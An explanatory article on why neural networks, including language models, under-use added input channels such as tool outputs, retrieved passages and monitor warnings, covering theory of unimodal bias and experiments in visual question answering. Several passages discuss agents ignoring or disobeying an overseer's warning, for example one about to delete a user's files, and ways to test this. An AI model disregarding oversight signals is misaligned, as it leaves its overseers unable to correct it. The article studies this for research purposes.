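# Will AI models learn to ignore new input channels such as oversight signals and tool outputs?

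## Input channels, and what it means for a model to ignore one

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Early models read only what a user typed. Current ones also read material that software adds while they work, such as a program's output, a page from a search engine, or a warning from a second system that watches for mistakes or misconduct. Each distinguishable source of information in a model's input is an *input channel*. Images, audio and depth readings count too. Researchers call different kinds of data *modalities*, and much of the older work is about them. Engineers can add a channel quickly, but whether the model uses it depends on training, and a model can keep answering as if the channel were not there.

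*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model asked to find the point on the curve y = ½x² − 9 nearest to the origin and give the square of its distance. With u standing for x², the squared distance is u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The model wrote a program that returned 17, so the correct answer was in its input, but it answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues saw this pattern often enough to name it "Tool Ignored".

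### How a channel reaches the model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a mechanism called *attention* computes a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, and training determines how the model sets those weights. A program's output arrives as more tokens in the same stream, and the design doesn't guarantee them a minimum weight.

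Training lowers a number called the *loss*. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is zero when the model was certain of that answer and one bit when the model gave it a probability of one half. *Gradient descent* computes how the loss would change with each of the network's internal numbers (its weights), moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A first long run over a vast body of text gives the model *parametric knowledge*, which is stored in its weights rather than read from its input. *Fine-tuning* continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes attempts instead of imitating correct text, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. None of these procedures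 has a separate term for consulting an input channel unless someone adds one, so the model consults a channel more if doing so lowers the loss or raises the reward.

Three kinds of input channel matter here. *Tool outputs* are the results a model gets when it runs code or calls a program. *Retrieved evidence* is text that a search step fetches and places in the prompt. This set-up is called retrieval-augmented generation, and *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) treats it as the predecessor of today's tool-calling agents. *Oversight signals* are information from those who supervise the model, such as a warning, critique, verdict or quality label.

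An oversight signal can reach a model through its input or through its training reward. Suppose a monitor notices that an agent is about to delete a user's files. If the monitor's message appears in the agent's input, the agent reads it, and the message is an input channel. If the monitor only lowers the reward during training, the agent never sees a message it could ignore. The penalty changes the weights directly, though the model may well learn something other than what the penalty's designers wanted. Evidence that models ignore warnings they read is therefore not evidence that penalties fail to shape them, or vice versa.

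### When a channel can lower the loss

Whether a model learns to ignore a channel depends on whether the channel carries information about the target that the other inputs and the model's own knowledge do not already supply. Without such information, the channel cannot lower the loss.

Write Y for the target, C for the new channel and X for everything else. The entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) gives the standard decomposition: the cross-entropy of a predictor equals this remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for getting the probabilities wrong. A perfect predictor brings the penalty to zero, so H(Y | X) is the lowest loss anyone can reach from X. Adding the channel moves that floor to H(Y | X, C). The difference is the most that the channel can be worth:

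H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C) = I(Y; C | X)

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information* between the target and the channel, given everything else. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* that adding an input lowers an ideal predictor's expected cross-entropy by exactly this amount, even when the predictor starts with prior information.

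Two lines show why the "given everything else" matters. Let X be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1:

- Copy: Y = X and C = X. Then I(Y; C) = 1 bit, but I(Y; C | X) = 0.
- Exclusive or: C is a separate coin flip, and Y = 1 when X and C differ, otherwise 0. Then I(Y; C) = 0, but I(Y; C | X) = 1 bit.

In the copy line, the channel is always right but adds nothing to the prediction. In the other line, the channel looks like noise on its own, but no predictor can do better than chance without it. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) uses both cases to check a method that splits information into what one input alone supplies, what two inputs share, and what appears only when they are combined. The conditional information includes the first and third parts but not the shared part.

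A channel like the one in the copy line is *redundant*, meaning it adds little information about the target beyond what the other inputs provide. A redundant channel can still be related to the target. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which one variable feeds a second, the second feeds a third, and only the third feeds the target. A common scoring method, which averages each variable's contribution over every order of adding them, gives the second variable a substantial score of 5/6. But a predictor that has the third variable can drop the second without losing accuracy.

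For a model that has memorised the capitals of Europe, a retrieved passage about Paris repeats what it already knows, whereas a customer's bank balance is information it could not have memorised. If the model can answer nearly all its training examples unaided, the retrieval channel is redundant during training, even if users will badly need it later. The problem is sharper for oversight signals, because the target is whatever training rewards. A warning may be highly informative about danger, but if the rewarded answer is the same with and without it, its conditional information about the target is zero and the loss does not train the model to heed it.

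The theorem of Gadgil and colleagues assumes "infinitely expressive" networks, and dropping that assumption changes the conclusion about tools. An infinitely expressive network would gain nothing from the program in the opening case, because 17 follows from the question by algebra. Real models make algebra mistakes, which is why people give them calculators. A channel's value to a real model is therefore the difference between the lowest loss the model can reach without the channel and the lowest it can reach with it. This difference can be positive even when the conditional information is zero, as with the calculator. It can also be zero when the conditional information is positive, as with a message in a code the model cannot break. *Fast Prediction of New Feature Utility* (2012) states a similar condition, that new information helps only if the class of predictors is rich enough to use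 it.

Researchers already measure versions of this on language models. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) scores retrieved passages by how much they reduce a model's uncertainty about the known correct answer, compared with having no passages. *InfoMem* (2026) values the notes an agent keeps while reading a long document using the same conditional information, but estimates it from single examples because the full quantity is too hard to compute.

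Even when the condition holds and a model could gain from using a channel, training won't necessarily teach it to do so. *Under-use* means relying on a channel so little that relying on it more would improve the model's answers, and ignoring the channel is the extreme case. *Over-trust* means following a channel even where it is wrong and the model had better grounds for another answer. Not using a redundant channel counts as neither.

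### Four things that look like ignoring

From the outside, the answer 18 fits several quite different accounts of what went on inside the model.

The information may have been lost before the model could use it. Software can cut off a long tool output before it reaches the model, or an early stage of the network can discard the relevant detail. *Do You Remember?* (2026) describes a possible example, in which an attempt to reconstruct faces from a language model's *hidden states*, the internal activations it computes at each layer, produced only noise. This is weak evidence because it rests on one kind of decoder, and the paper also reports that a little visual signal survived.

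Information can also be *encoded but unused*, meaning that an outside observer can read it from the model's activations but it does not affect the answer. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that set one key to "apple" and later another key to "banana", with filler after each, then asked for the first key. When one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, named a wrong candidate, a simple readout of its last layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With filler stretches of 1,024 tokens, the same model gave 0 right answers out of 400, which rose to 399 when the prompt restated the correct pair near the question. The tasks are artificial and the models have only two or three billion parameters, but the gap between what the model encodes and what it answers is hard to dismiss. *Signals Are Present, Predictions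 Fail* (2026) describes something similar for facts about diagrams in models that read images.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains how a network early in training can hold a fact without expressing it. The output layer reads the hidden state along particular directions. If the hidden state separates singular from plural subjects along a different direction, the information is present, but the output does not reflect it until training aligns the two directions.

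A model can use an input channel and still fail because it combines the facts wrongly. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models picture cards with prices, weights and compatibility rules. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly from single cards, but when it had to choose a combination from eight cards to satisfy all the limits, only 19.75% of its choices were valid. Giving it the facts as text raised that to 33.5%. Most of the difficulty was in combining the facts, and a better picture channel would not have fixed that.

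Sometimes the model considered the channel's input and was right to discount it. The models in these experiments wrote the programs themselves, and programs can have bugs. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly when they steered models to accept every tool result. The standard prompt for one of their models even includes the statement that "you can choose to believe or not believe" the result.

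The remaining possibility is that the model understood the input and disobeyed it. This can happen only when a channel carries instructions or norms as well as facts, so it applies mainly to oversight signals. Xu and colleagues inserted short messages into the models' reasoning, telling them either to trust the code's result or to rethink, and the models did not always comply. Xu and colleagues blame the general tendency of language models to hallucinate, but their data cannot show whether the models failed to register the messages or understood them and did not follow them. The difference matters to a supervisor because clearer wording might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

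### What the tests can show

An *ablation test* removes or scrambles a channel and measures how far performance falls. It can give clear results. In *OmniGUI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate smartphones, removing audio and video lowered Gemini 3 Pro's exact-match score by 10.5% on tasks that depended on them. On tasks where audio and video were present but not needed, the score changed by 0.3%.

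The measured effect of removing a channel depends heavily on what replaces it. In a test from *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.703 with no image, 0.633 with an empty image and 0.266 with an unrelated one. *Malformer* (2026) describes a malware detector with four kinds of input. Giving it an image made entirely of zeros or ones heavily skewed its predictions, whereas silencing the output of the image branch lowered performance by 0.4 percentage points. Some of the fall in an ablation test may therefore occur because the replacement is unusual. Karim and colleagues try to limit this by blanking out only the content of the evidence and keeping the labels and layout around it, but they concede that even the word "redacted" is not neutral.

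Even a real drop in accuracy when a channel is removed shows only that the model depends on it, and that dependence can be harmful. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model under instructions to answer only from retrieved passages. When the real passages were replaced with true but irrelevant ones, the model abstained on all 147 questions and so got none right, which would look like very good use of retrieval on an ablation test. With no passages at all, it was about six percentage points more accurate than with the real ones, because it could fall back on what it knew. The comparison is not perfectly matched, since the no-passage condition needed a different instruction. A channel can also help and hurt at the same time. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), a model diagnosed other agents' failed runs in cases where the text record was sufficient. Removing all the images raised its accuracy at naming the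 faulty stage from 52.8% to 63.2% but lowered its accuracy at naming the cause from 29.6% to 24.8%.

An unchanged score after ablation is also unreliable evidence that a model ignores an input. In the copy line above, a model that relies on C when it is present and on X otherwise loses nothing when C is removed. *MM-SHAP* (2022) describes a case where the inputs are not redundant. A model that compares a picture with a caption and correctly reports a mismatch will also report a mismatch after someone deletes the picture, so its score stays the same even though it used both inputs.

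Establishing that a model under-uses an input also requires evidence that using it more would help. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) measured the share of accuracy that a gesture-recognition network owed to each kind of input, given the other. Depth readings scored 0.63 and colour images 0.01. The low score for colour could mean that colour was redundant. But when they changed the training to push the network towards the neglected input, it generalised better, so the network had something to gain from using that input more.

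A *conflict test* makes a channel disagree with another source and records which one the model follows. This avoids the problem of redundancy, because the two sources no longer give the same answer. The channel must be right in some trials and wrong in others, or a model that always follows it could appear to have good judgement. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) found that models followed a conclusion stated in a tool's output even when it was false. When the output contained a measurement instead, and the answer was one elementary step away, accuracy fell by up to 43 points. Evidently, the same models can over-trust a tool in one case and show something like under-use of it in another, though they may simply be unable to take the step. When a model keeps its own answer in a conflict, the choice alone does not show whether it missed the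 channel or considered it and rejected it.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes *probing*, in which researchers run a model, record its activations, and train a small separate classifier to predict some property from them. Good probes come with controls, such as training the same classifier on random labels, to check that it is not just memorising. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a toy network that takes three numbers. One internal unit computes the sum of the first two, another holds the third, and another adds up all three. The output depends only on the last of these units, so a probe can perfectly recover the sum of the first two numbers from a unit that has no effect on the output.

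To test whether a model uses the information a probe has found, researchers must intervene. They can erase the direction in which the probe found the property, or copy activations from one run into another (*activation patching*), and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that unchanged behaviour after erasure does not establish that the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or have another path to the same answer. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent.

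*From Perception to Integration* (2026) studies models that judge images in three ways: it collects their direct answers, reads the same facts from their hidden states, and swaps hidden states between images to see whether the answer changes. Researchers could use the same methods to study how a model handles a monitor's warning. They could ask the model whether the warning is present, probe its hidden states for the warning, and patch activations from a run with the warning into a run without it to see whether the model's next action changes.

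## Theory: what training does with an input that largely repeats another

A network trained on two inputs at once often learns from one first and makes little use of the other, either temporarily or permanently. Researchers call this *unimodal bias*. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) calculated how long this bias lasts in a network simple enough to describe with a few equations.

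Their *deep linear networks* are stacks of layers that only multiply and add, so the whole stack computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Training is still complicated, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. The network predicts a number y from two inputs, A and B. All weights start small and random, and gradient descent lowers the average squared error. In *late fusion*, each input passes through its own branch, and the network adds the branches' results at the end. In *early fusion*, the first layer combines the inputs, and they share every layer after it.

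### Why one input has to wait

In the smallest possible late-fusion network, each of the two branches multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight v, and the branches have separate weights. Within a branch, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while they are near zero. As each grows, it speeds up the other, which makes the growth exponential, at a rate set by the covariance between that branch's input and the target. The weights in the branch whose input has the larger covariance therefore grow large first.

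Once branch A has fitted as much of y as it can, the loss stops falling. Branch B's weights are still tiny, so their gradients are tiny too. The network is now near a *saddle*, a point where the loss is locally flat even though some direction leads to a lower loss. The loss curve plateaus, and the network ignores B for as long as the plateau lasts. Eventually B's weights grow large enough to matter, the loss drops again, and the network settles on the best weights for both inputs.

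Early fusion removes the plateau because A and B share the output weight v. Learning A makes v large, and the gradient on B's first-layer weight is proportional to v, so that gradient becomes large too. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network has only two kinds of resting point, one with all weights at zero and one at the best solution. The network makes a single transition between them and learns both inputs at almost the same time.

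### How long the wait is

Let t_A and t_B be the times at which the network has learned each input, where A is the one it learns first. For a two-layer late-fusion network with small starting weights, Zhang and colleagues derive

t_B / t_A = 1 + (‖S_yA‖ − ‖S_yB‖) / ‖S_yB − S_yA S_A⁻¹ S_AB‖

S_yA and S_yB are the covariances of the target with inputs A and B over the training data. S_A is the covariance of A with itself, and S_AB is the covariance between A and B. If the inputs have many components, these are vectors and matrices, S_A⁻¹ is a matrix inverse, and the double bars denote a vector's length.

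The numerator is A's initial advantage in speed. In the denominator, S_yA S_A⁻¹ is the weight the network gives A during the plateau. The subtraction leaves the covariance between B and the error that remains when the network predicts from A alone, which is the only signal left for learning to use B.

Suppose inputs A and B are single numbers with variance 1, and their covariances with the target are 1.0 and 0.8 respectively. If the correlation between A and B is r, the ratio becomes 1 + 0.2 / (0.8 − r).

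| Correlation between A and B | t_B / t_A | Best weight on B | Fall in mean squared error from adding B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 0.79 | 21 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

In the row for 0.75, most of the time needed to learn branch B comes after the network has learned branch A. Suppose the weights start at one millionth. A's weights grow at rate 1.0 and reach about 1 after 13.8 units of time. By then B's weights, growing at rate 0.8, have reached 0.06, and at that rate they would reach about 1 in another 3.5 units. But A has removed most of the error that B could have explained, so B's rate falls to 0.05. B's weights therefore take another 55 units, and the network learns B at time 69, five times as late as A.

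At a correlation of 0.8, the network never learns B, even though B is not a copy of A and predicts the target quite well by itself. A already provides everything linear that B could contribute, so B is a redundant channel for this network. The infinite case that Zhang and colleagues simulate is more extreme, because one input is a fixed multiple of the other.

As the last column shows, the long delays in this example occur where B adds almost nothing, so a network that ignores B loses little on data like its training data. But it would lose a lot if A became unreliable after training, because it would not have learned to rely on B.

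The delayed input can be the more useful one, though. The order depends on each input's covariance with the target, which reflects the input's scale as well as how much it explains. Let A and B be uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and let y = A + 3B. The covariances are 4 and 3, so the network learns A first because of its larger scale, even though A accounts for 4 units of the target's variance and B for 9. Zhang and colleagues call this "superficial modality preference".

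The plateau also distorts the weight on the first input, A. In the row for 0.6, the network gives A a weight of 1.0 during the plateau, although the best weight is 0.81. The excess makes up for part of B's missing contribution, and training removes it only once the network learns B.

In networks with more layers, the delay depends on where the network combines the inputs. If it combines them only at the end, extra depth slows both branches equally and the ratio of their learning times stays the same. If it combines them earlier, learning A strengthens the shared layers, which then help B, and the delay shortens. Zhang and colleagues tested this on networks with nonlinear units. Each example was a pair of images of handwritten digits, and noise corrupted one image in 60% of examples and the other in 20%. In a five-layer fully connected network, the noisier input took 1.30 times as long to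 learn as the cleaner one when the images were combined in the first layer, and 6.38 times as long when they were combined in the last. In convolutional networks, which are specialised for images, the ratio ranged only from 1.04 to 2.53. The pattern therefore also appears in nonlinear networks, but the size of the effect varies considerably with the architecture.

### How a passing neglect becomes permanent

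With enough data, the linear network eventually learns B unless B is wholly redundant, but this no longer holds when data is scarce. Zhang and colleagues gave each input 50 components and compared training on 700 examples with training on 70. With 700 examples, both kinds of network ended up with lower error on new data than any network that used only one input.

With 70 examples, the late-fusion network learned A and then started to *overfit* it, fitting accidents of the training examples that do not recur in new data. During the plateau, the training loss was flat but the error on new data was rising. Engineers often guard against overfitting with early stopping, which means halting training when the error on new data is lowest. That error was lowest just after the network had learned A, so stopping then would make the neglect of B permanent. Training until the network had also learned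 B left it overfitted to A, and it could then perform worse than a network trained on A alone. The early-fusion network avoided this problem because it learned both inputs before the overfitting began.

Depth may produce lasting neglect in a second way. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, found that disturbing one source of input early in training can permanently impair a network's ability to combine sources. This happened even in deep linear networks, though not in shallow ones. A follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), analyses networks with two pathways, like an animal's two eyes, and finds them most sensitive to early deficits. A channel that engineers add after the main training has had the most extreme form of early deficit, complete absence. The comparison is imperfect,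 because the networks studied have a separate pathway for each input.

### A head start from random initialisation

In the linear theory, the data determine which input the network learns first. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a nonlinear network, chance also affects the order. The proof covers a classifier with late fusion, in which each input has its own one-layer encoder and the network adds up the encoders' outputs. The output of each encoder unit is zero for negative values, rises slowly for small positive values, and rises linearly for larger ones.

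The slow initial rise is what makes luck matter. For each class, let G measure how well the best-matching unit in an encoder has lined up with the feature that identifies the class. Near the start of training, one step changes it roughly as follows:

G(next) ≈ G + (step size) × (signal strength) × G^(q−1)

The exponent q describes the curve of the units and is at least 3. With q = 3, growth is proportional to the square of G, so a unit that starts ahead increases its relative lead. Suppose the two inputs have equal signal strength and their best units start at 0.0011 and 0.0010. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.011, so a 10% lead has grown to about ninety to one. In the linear network, where growth is proportional to G, two inputs with equal rates would keep the same 10% gap until the first had taken over.

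After that, the loss falls mainly through the leading input, and Huang and colleagues prove that the other input's encoder stays near its random starting point until training has nearly converged. Which input leads can differ from class to class. A stronger signal makes an input more likely to lead, but the weaker input still has a real chance of leading because its units may happen to start closer to the right direction.

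This can make the network less accurate on new cases than one trained on the better input alone, although the training error reaches zero either way. In their model, each input is uninformative in a small share of cases. Suppose that share is 1% for input A and 5% for input B, and that the jointly trained network learns to use A for 80% of the classes and B for the rest. It then errs in about 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8% of new cases, whereas a network trained on A alone errs in 1%. Huang and colleagues also trained a product classifier on images and text, and found that its image encoder had learned nothing usable for some classes, such as "fabric", that a classifier trained only on images could recognise.

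The proof assumes a large number of classes and very small training steps, and it covers only late fusion. It still gives reason to doubt that a network neglects an input only when the input is weak, which is one way to read the linear result.

### Training stops when the errors run out

*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023) models what a network learns as a list of features, without using the network's equations. In any example, a feature can point to the right label, point to the wrong one, or be absent. Its *predicting probability* is how often it points to the right one. The network learns features in descending order of this probability and stops when it makes no more errors on the training data. It classifies an example by a majority vote of the features it has learned, and guesses if there is a tie.

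They illustrate this with four training examples. Features f1, f2 and f3 belong to the first input, and g1, g2 and g3 to the second. Feature h is a *paired feature*, which exists only in the combination of the two inputs. A plus means the feature points to the right label, a minus means it points to the wrong one, and a 0 means it is absent.

| Example | f1 (0.20) | g1 (0.15) | f2 (0.10) | g2 (0.08) | f3 (0.05) | g3 (0.02) | h (0.28) |
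|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | + | + | + | − | + | + | + |
| b | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | − | + |
| c | + | − | + | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| d | + | + | − | + | + | 0 | + |

A network that receives only the first input learns f1 first, which does not determine the answer for example b. Adding f2 settles b but produces a tie on d, and adding f3 breaks the tie, so the network learns all three. A network that receives only the second input learns g1, g2 and g3 for the same reason. Two separately trained networks therefore learn six features in total.

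Without h, a single network trained on both inputs first learns f1, which leaves b undecided. It then learns g1, which settles b but ties the vote on c, and then f2, which makes the vote right on all four examples. Training stops with three of the six features learned. (The paper's text names g2 in place of g1, but the order it states puts g1 second.) If h is available, the network learns h first, which leaves only c undecided. It then learns f1, which settles c, and stops. It has learned nothing that the second input could contribute by itself. On a new example where h and f1 are both absent, it has to guess, even if g1 would have given the answer.

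Du and colleagues call the effect "Modality Laziness". They assume the order of learning rather than derive it, citing earlier findings that networks tend to learn easy features. They also idealise by having learning stop completely, since cross-entropy never quite reaches zero and some gradient always remains. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) briefly derives a more realistic version, in which the gradient on the weaker input's encoder is proportional to the remaining error. That gradient therefore shrinks as the stronger input reduces the error, however poor the weaker encoder still is.

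The effect shows up in real networks. Du and colleagues trained a network on pictures and audio together from VGG-Sound, a collection of video clips with 309 kinds of sound. They then froze its picture encoder and trained a simple classifier on top. The classifier was right 15.6% of the time, compared with 23.2% when the picture encoder had been trained without audio. They found the same weakness with all six optimisers they tried (the algorithms that carry out gradient descent).

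Du and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, Uni-Modal Teacher, they train a separate network on each input, then train the joint network with an extra penalty whenever a branch's features differ from those of its single-input counterpart. The penalty keeps both branches learning after the joint network has no training errors left to correct. This method raised accuracy on VGG-Sound from 49.5% to 53.5%. Dropping one input's features at random during training, which takes less computation, reached 51.4%. The second remedy, Uni-Modal Ensemble, replaces joint training with an average of the separate networks' predictions. On UCF101, a set of videos of human actions, it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 86.8%. Averaging cannot capture paired features, so they recommend it only where each input is informative by itself.

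That condition limits what carries over to oversight. A warning such as "this command deletes user files" is of little use without the command, the task and the user's instructions. So it would make little sense to train a separate network only on warnings, or to average its predictions with the agent's.

### Does the theory reach language models?

None of these theorems covers a trained language model that receives a new text channel, so applying them to one is an inference. The first objection is that the long delays come from late fusion, while a tool's output enters a language model as tokens, which looks much more like early fusion. The number 17 in a program's output has the same internal representation at the model's first layer as the number 17 in a user's question, apart from its position, and it passes through the same attention and later layers. No new branch has to grow from near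 zero. The same holds for a retrieved passage or a written warning. By the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues, the model should learn to use such a channel without a long delay.

The objection is reasonable, but early fusion doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to use both inputs. Zhang and colleagues found an exception when they trained two-layer nonlinear networks to compute the sum of a plain number and an exclusive-or of two other values. Late-fusion networks always succeeded, but early-fusion networks sometimes got stuck using only the plain number when it varied widely. Sharing layers helps when the network can use both inputs in the same simple way, but it can hinder learning when the second input needs features of its own.

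Attention weights can also come to favour one source, even in shared layers. *RollingQ* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in networks that combine two inputs through attention. The input with better features receives more attention, which sends a larger gradient to its encoder and improves its features further. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that attention heads which start out nearly alike first converge on the same strongest source. (A *transformer* is the attention-based design behind today's language models, and a head is one of its parallel attention units.) *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that when all weights start small, the ones that control attention stay tiny while other weights learn first. These results suggest that unimodal bias can occur in a network with shared layers. But they mostly describe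 training from scratch, and a language model about to be given a new tool has already learned to attend to text.

The model's prior knowledge is a reason to expect it to neglect a new channel. If input A is the question together with everything the model has stored in its weights, and input B is the new channel, then fine-tuning begins where the plateau begins, with A already learned. How fast the model learns to use B depends on the covariance between B and the errors that A leaves, which is the denominator of the formula. On training examples the model can already answer, almost no errors are left, so the channel is redundant and the model learns to use it slowly. The work of Du and colleagues suggests the same, because a model that starts with most of the useful features soon makes few mistakes.

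Some theory of fine-tuning supports this half of the analogy. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies a linear network in which each input component has its own chain of weights. Fine-tuning this network works as if every newly used component were penalised, while components already in use from earlier training are not penalised as long as their weights keep the same sign. If an old component and a new one explain the data equally well, training favours the old one. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) is closer to language models. In its theory, a gate selects between a predictor stored in the weights and one that reads the context, and it shifts towards the stored predictor wherever that one already predicts well. The paper also reports that real language models use context less when they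 have to memorise more.

Other results show that earlier training does not necessarily prevent a model from learning to use a new channel. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a feature that was absent from pretraining, without losing the old ones. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, finds four regimes in diagonal linear networks, only some of which let fine-tuning refine old features. The regime depends on the data and on the size of each layer's weights before pretraining. We cannot determine from this result which regime a commercial language model is in.

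*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that the longer models trained on text alone before images were added, the worse they were at understanding and generating images. The prior learned from text may have interfered with learning from images, but the decline could just as well come from the smaller supply of images. Each model trained on a trillion tokens in total, starting with between zero and 800 billion tokens of pure text, and images made up half of the mixture that followed. A model that began with 800 billion tokens of text therefore saw about 100 billion tokens of image data, compared with 500 billion for one that trained on the mixture throughout.

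Together, the two halves of the analogy give reason to expect neglect only in some cases. A language model can already read a new text channel, so it should learn to use one quickly if its training data contain many examples that it gets wrong without the channel and would get right with it. Adding examples that it can already answer unaided won't help much. For a tool, though, engineers can choose questions that the model gets wrong without it.

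That is harder to arrange for a warning. If a monitor reads only the agent's own transcript, its warnings will correlate strongly with text the agent has already read, and in the formula such correlation can shrink the error left for B to explain. If the monitor also sees something the agent cannot, such as another system's logs, training would have more error to reduce by using the warnings, provided that the reward depends on whether the agent heeds them.

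## Experiments on networks trained with two kinds of input from the start

Researchers saw networks neglect an input years before anyone had a theory of why. The first clear cases came from *visual question answering*, in which a network receives a photograph and a question about it and gives a short answer.

### Answering without looking

In the most widely used dataset of such questions, a network could do well without the photograph. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while looking at the photographs and rarely asked about things that weren't there. Over the whole dataset, a network that received only the question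 scored 48.2%, and the best of the networks that also received the photograph scored 60.4%.

Goyal and colleagues tried to make the photograph more useful for answering the question. They showed workers a question, its photograph and 24 similar photographs, and asked them to pick one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A network that uses only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong. Evening out the answers across the whole dataset would not have had this effect, because the uncertainty that remains once the question is known, H(Y | X) in the earlier notation, has to rise. For 22% of questions the workers found no suitable photograph, for example because every banana in the 24 photographs was yellow.

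The network that had scored 60.4% dropped to 54.2% on the balanced questions. It reached 56.1% when retrained on the same amount of balanced data, and 59.1% when retrained on the full balanced set, which was about twice as large. So changing the training data without adding to it recovered less than a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be because the balanced questions are harder, since the paired photographs were chosen to look alike.

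Training and test questions in the balanced dataset still had similar answers, so a guess learned in training still helped in the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) tried to remove this weakness by rearranging the data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. In one version, "tennis" was the most frequent answer to sport questions in training and "skiing" was the most frequent in the test. The best network's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and the question-only network's fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. On yes-or-no questions, the best network scored 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

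This tests whether a network follows the photograph or the habits it learned in training when the two conflict. The best network still beat the question-only one by 20 points, so it was using the photograph, but far less than it should have. Agrawal and colleagues also built a network with separate parts for recognising what is in the photograph and for working out what kind of answer the question needs. It did better on the rearranged test than the network they adapted it from.

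### When an extra input lowers accuracy

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that a network with two inputs often does worse than a network with only one of them, even though it could match that network by setting the weights on the other input to zero. They trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in Kinetics, a collection of video clips, from the pictures, the sound and the *optical flow* (the motion between frames).

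| Inputs | Best single-input network | Joint network | Joint network with reweighted losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and sound | 72.6% | 71.4% | 74.7% |
| Pictures and flow | 72.6% | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| Flow and sound | 62.1% | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| All three | 72.6% | 70.0% | 74.9% |

The joint networks were usually more accurate on the training clips and always less accurate on new ones, so they were overfitting. The sound network overfitted most and the picture network least, but a joint network trains both parts on one schedule, which suits neither. Standard precautions against overfitting hardly helped. Randomly switching off units during training made the joint network only 0.3 points more accurate than the picture-only one, and stopping training early left the picture branch undertrained.

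Wang and colleagues' remedy, Gradient-Blending, attaches one classifier to each input and another to their combination, and trains on a weighted sum of the classifiers' losses. For each classifier, a short trial run measures G, the fall in its loss on held-out data, and O, the growth of the gap between its held-out loss and its training loss. Each classifier's weight is proportional to G/O². If pictures have G = 1 and O = 1, and sound has G = 0.5 and O = 4, sound gets 0.5/16, or about 3%, of the weight that pictures get.

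The weights for pictures and sound were even more lopsided: 0.63 for pictures, 0.014 for sound and 0.36 for the combination. The improvement therefore didn't come from pushing the network towards its weaker input. Sound still reached the output through the combined classifier, and accuracy rose most on actions such as clapping and laughing, where sound is informative. The original joint network had apparently learned too many incidental details of the soundtracks rather than ignoring them.

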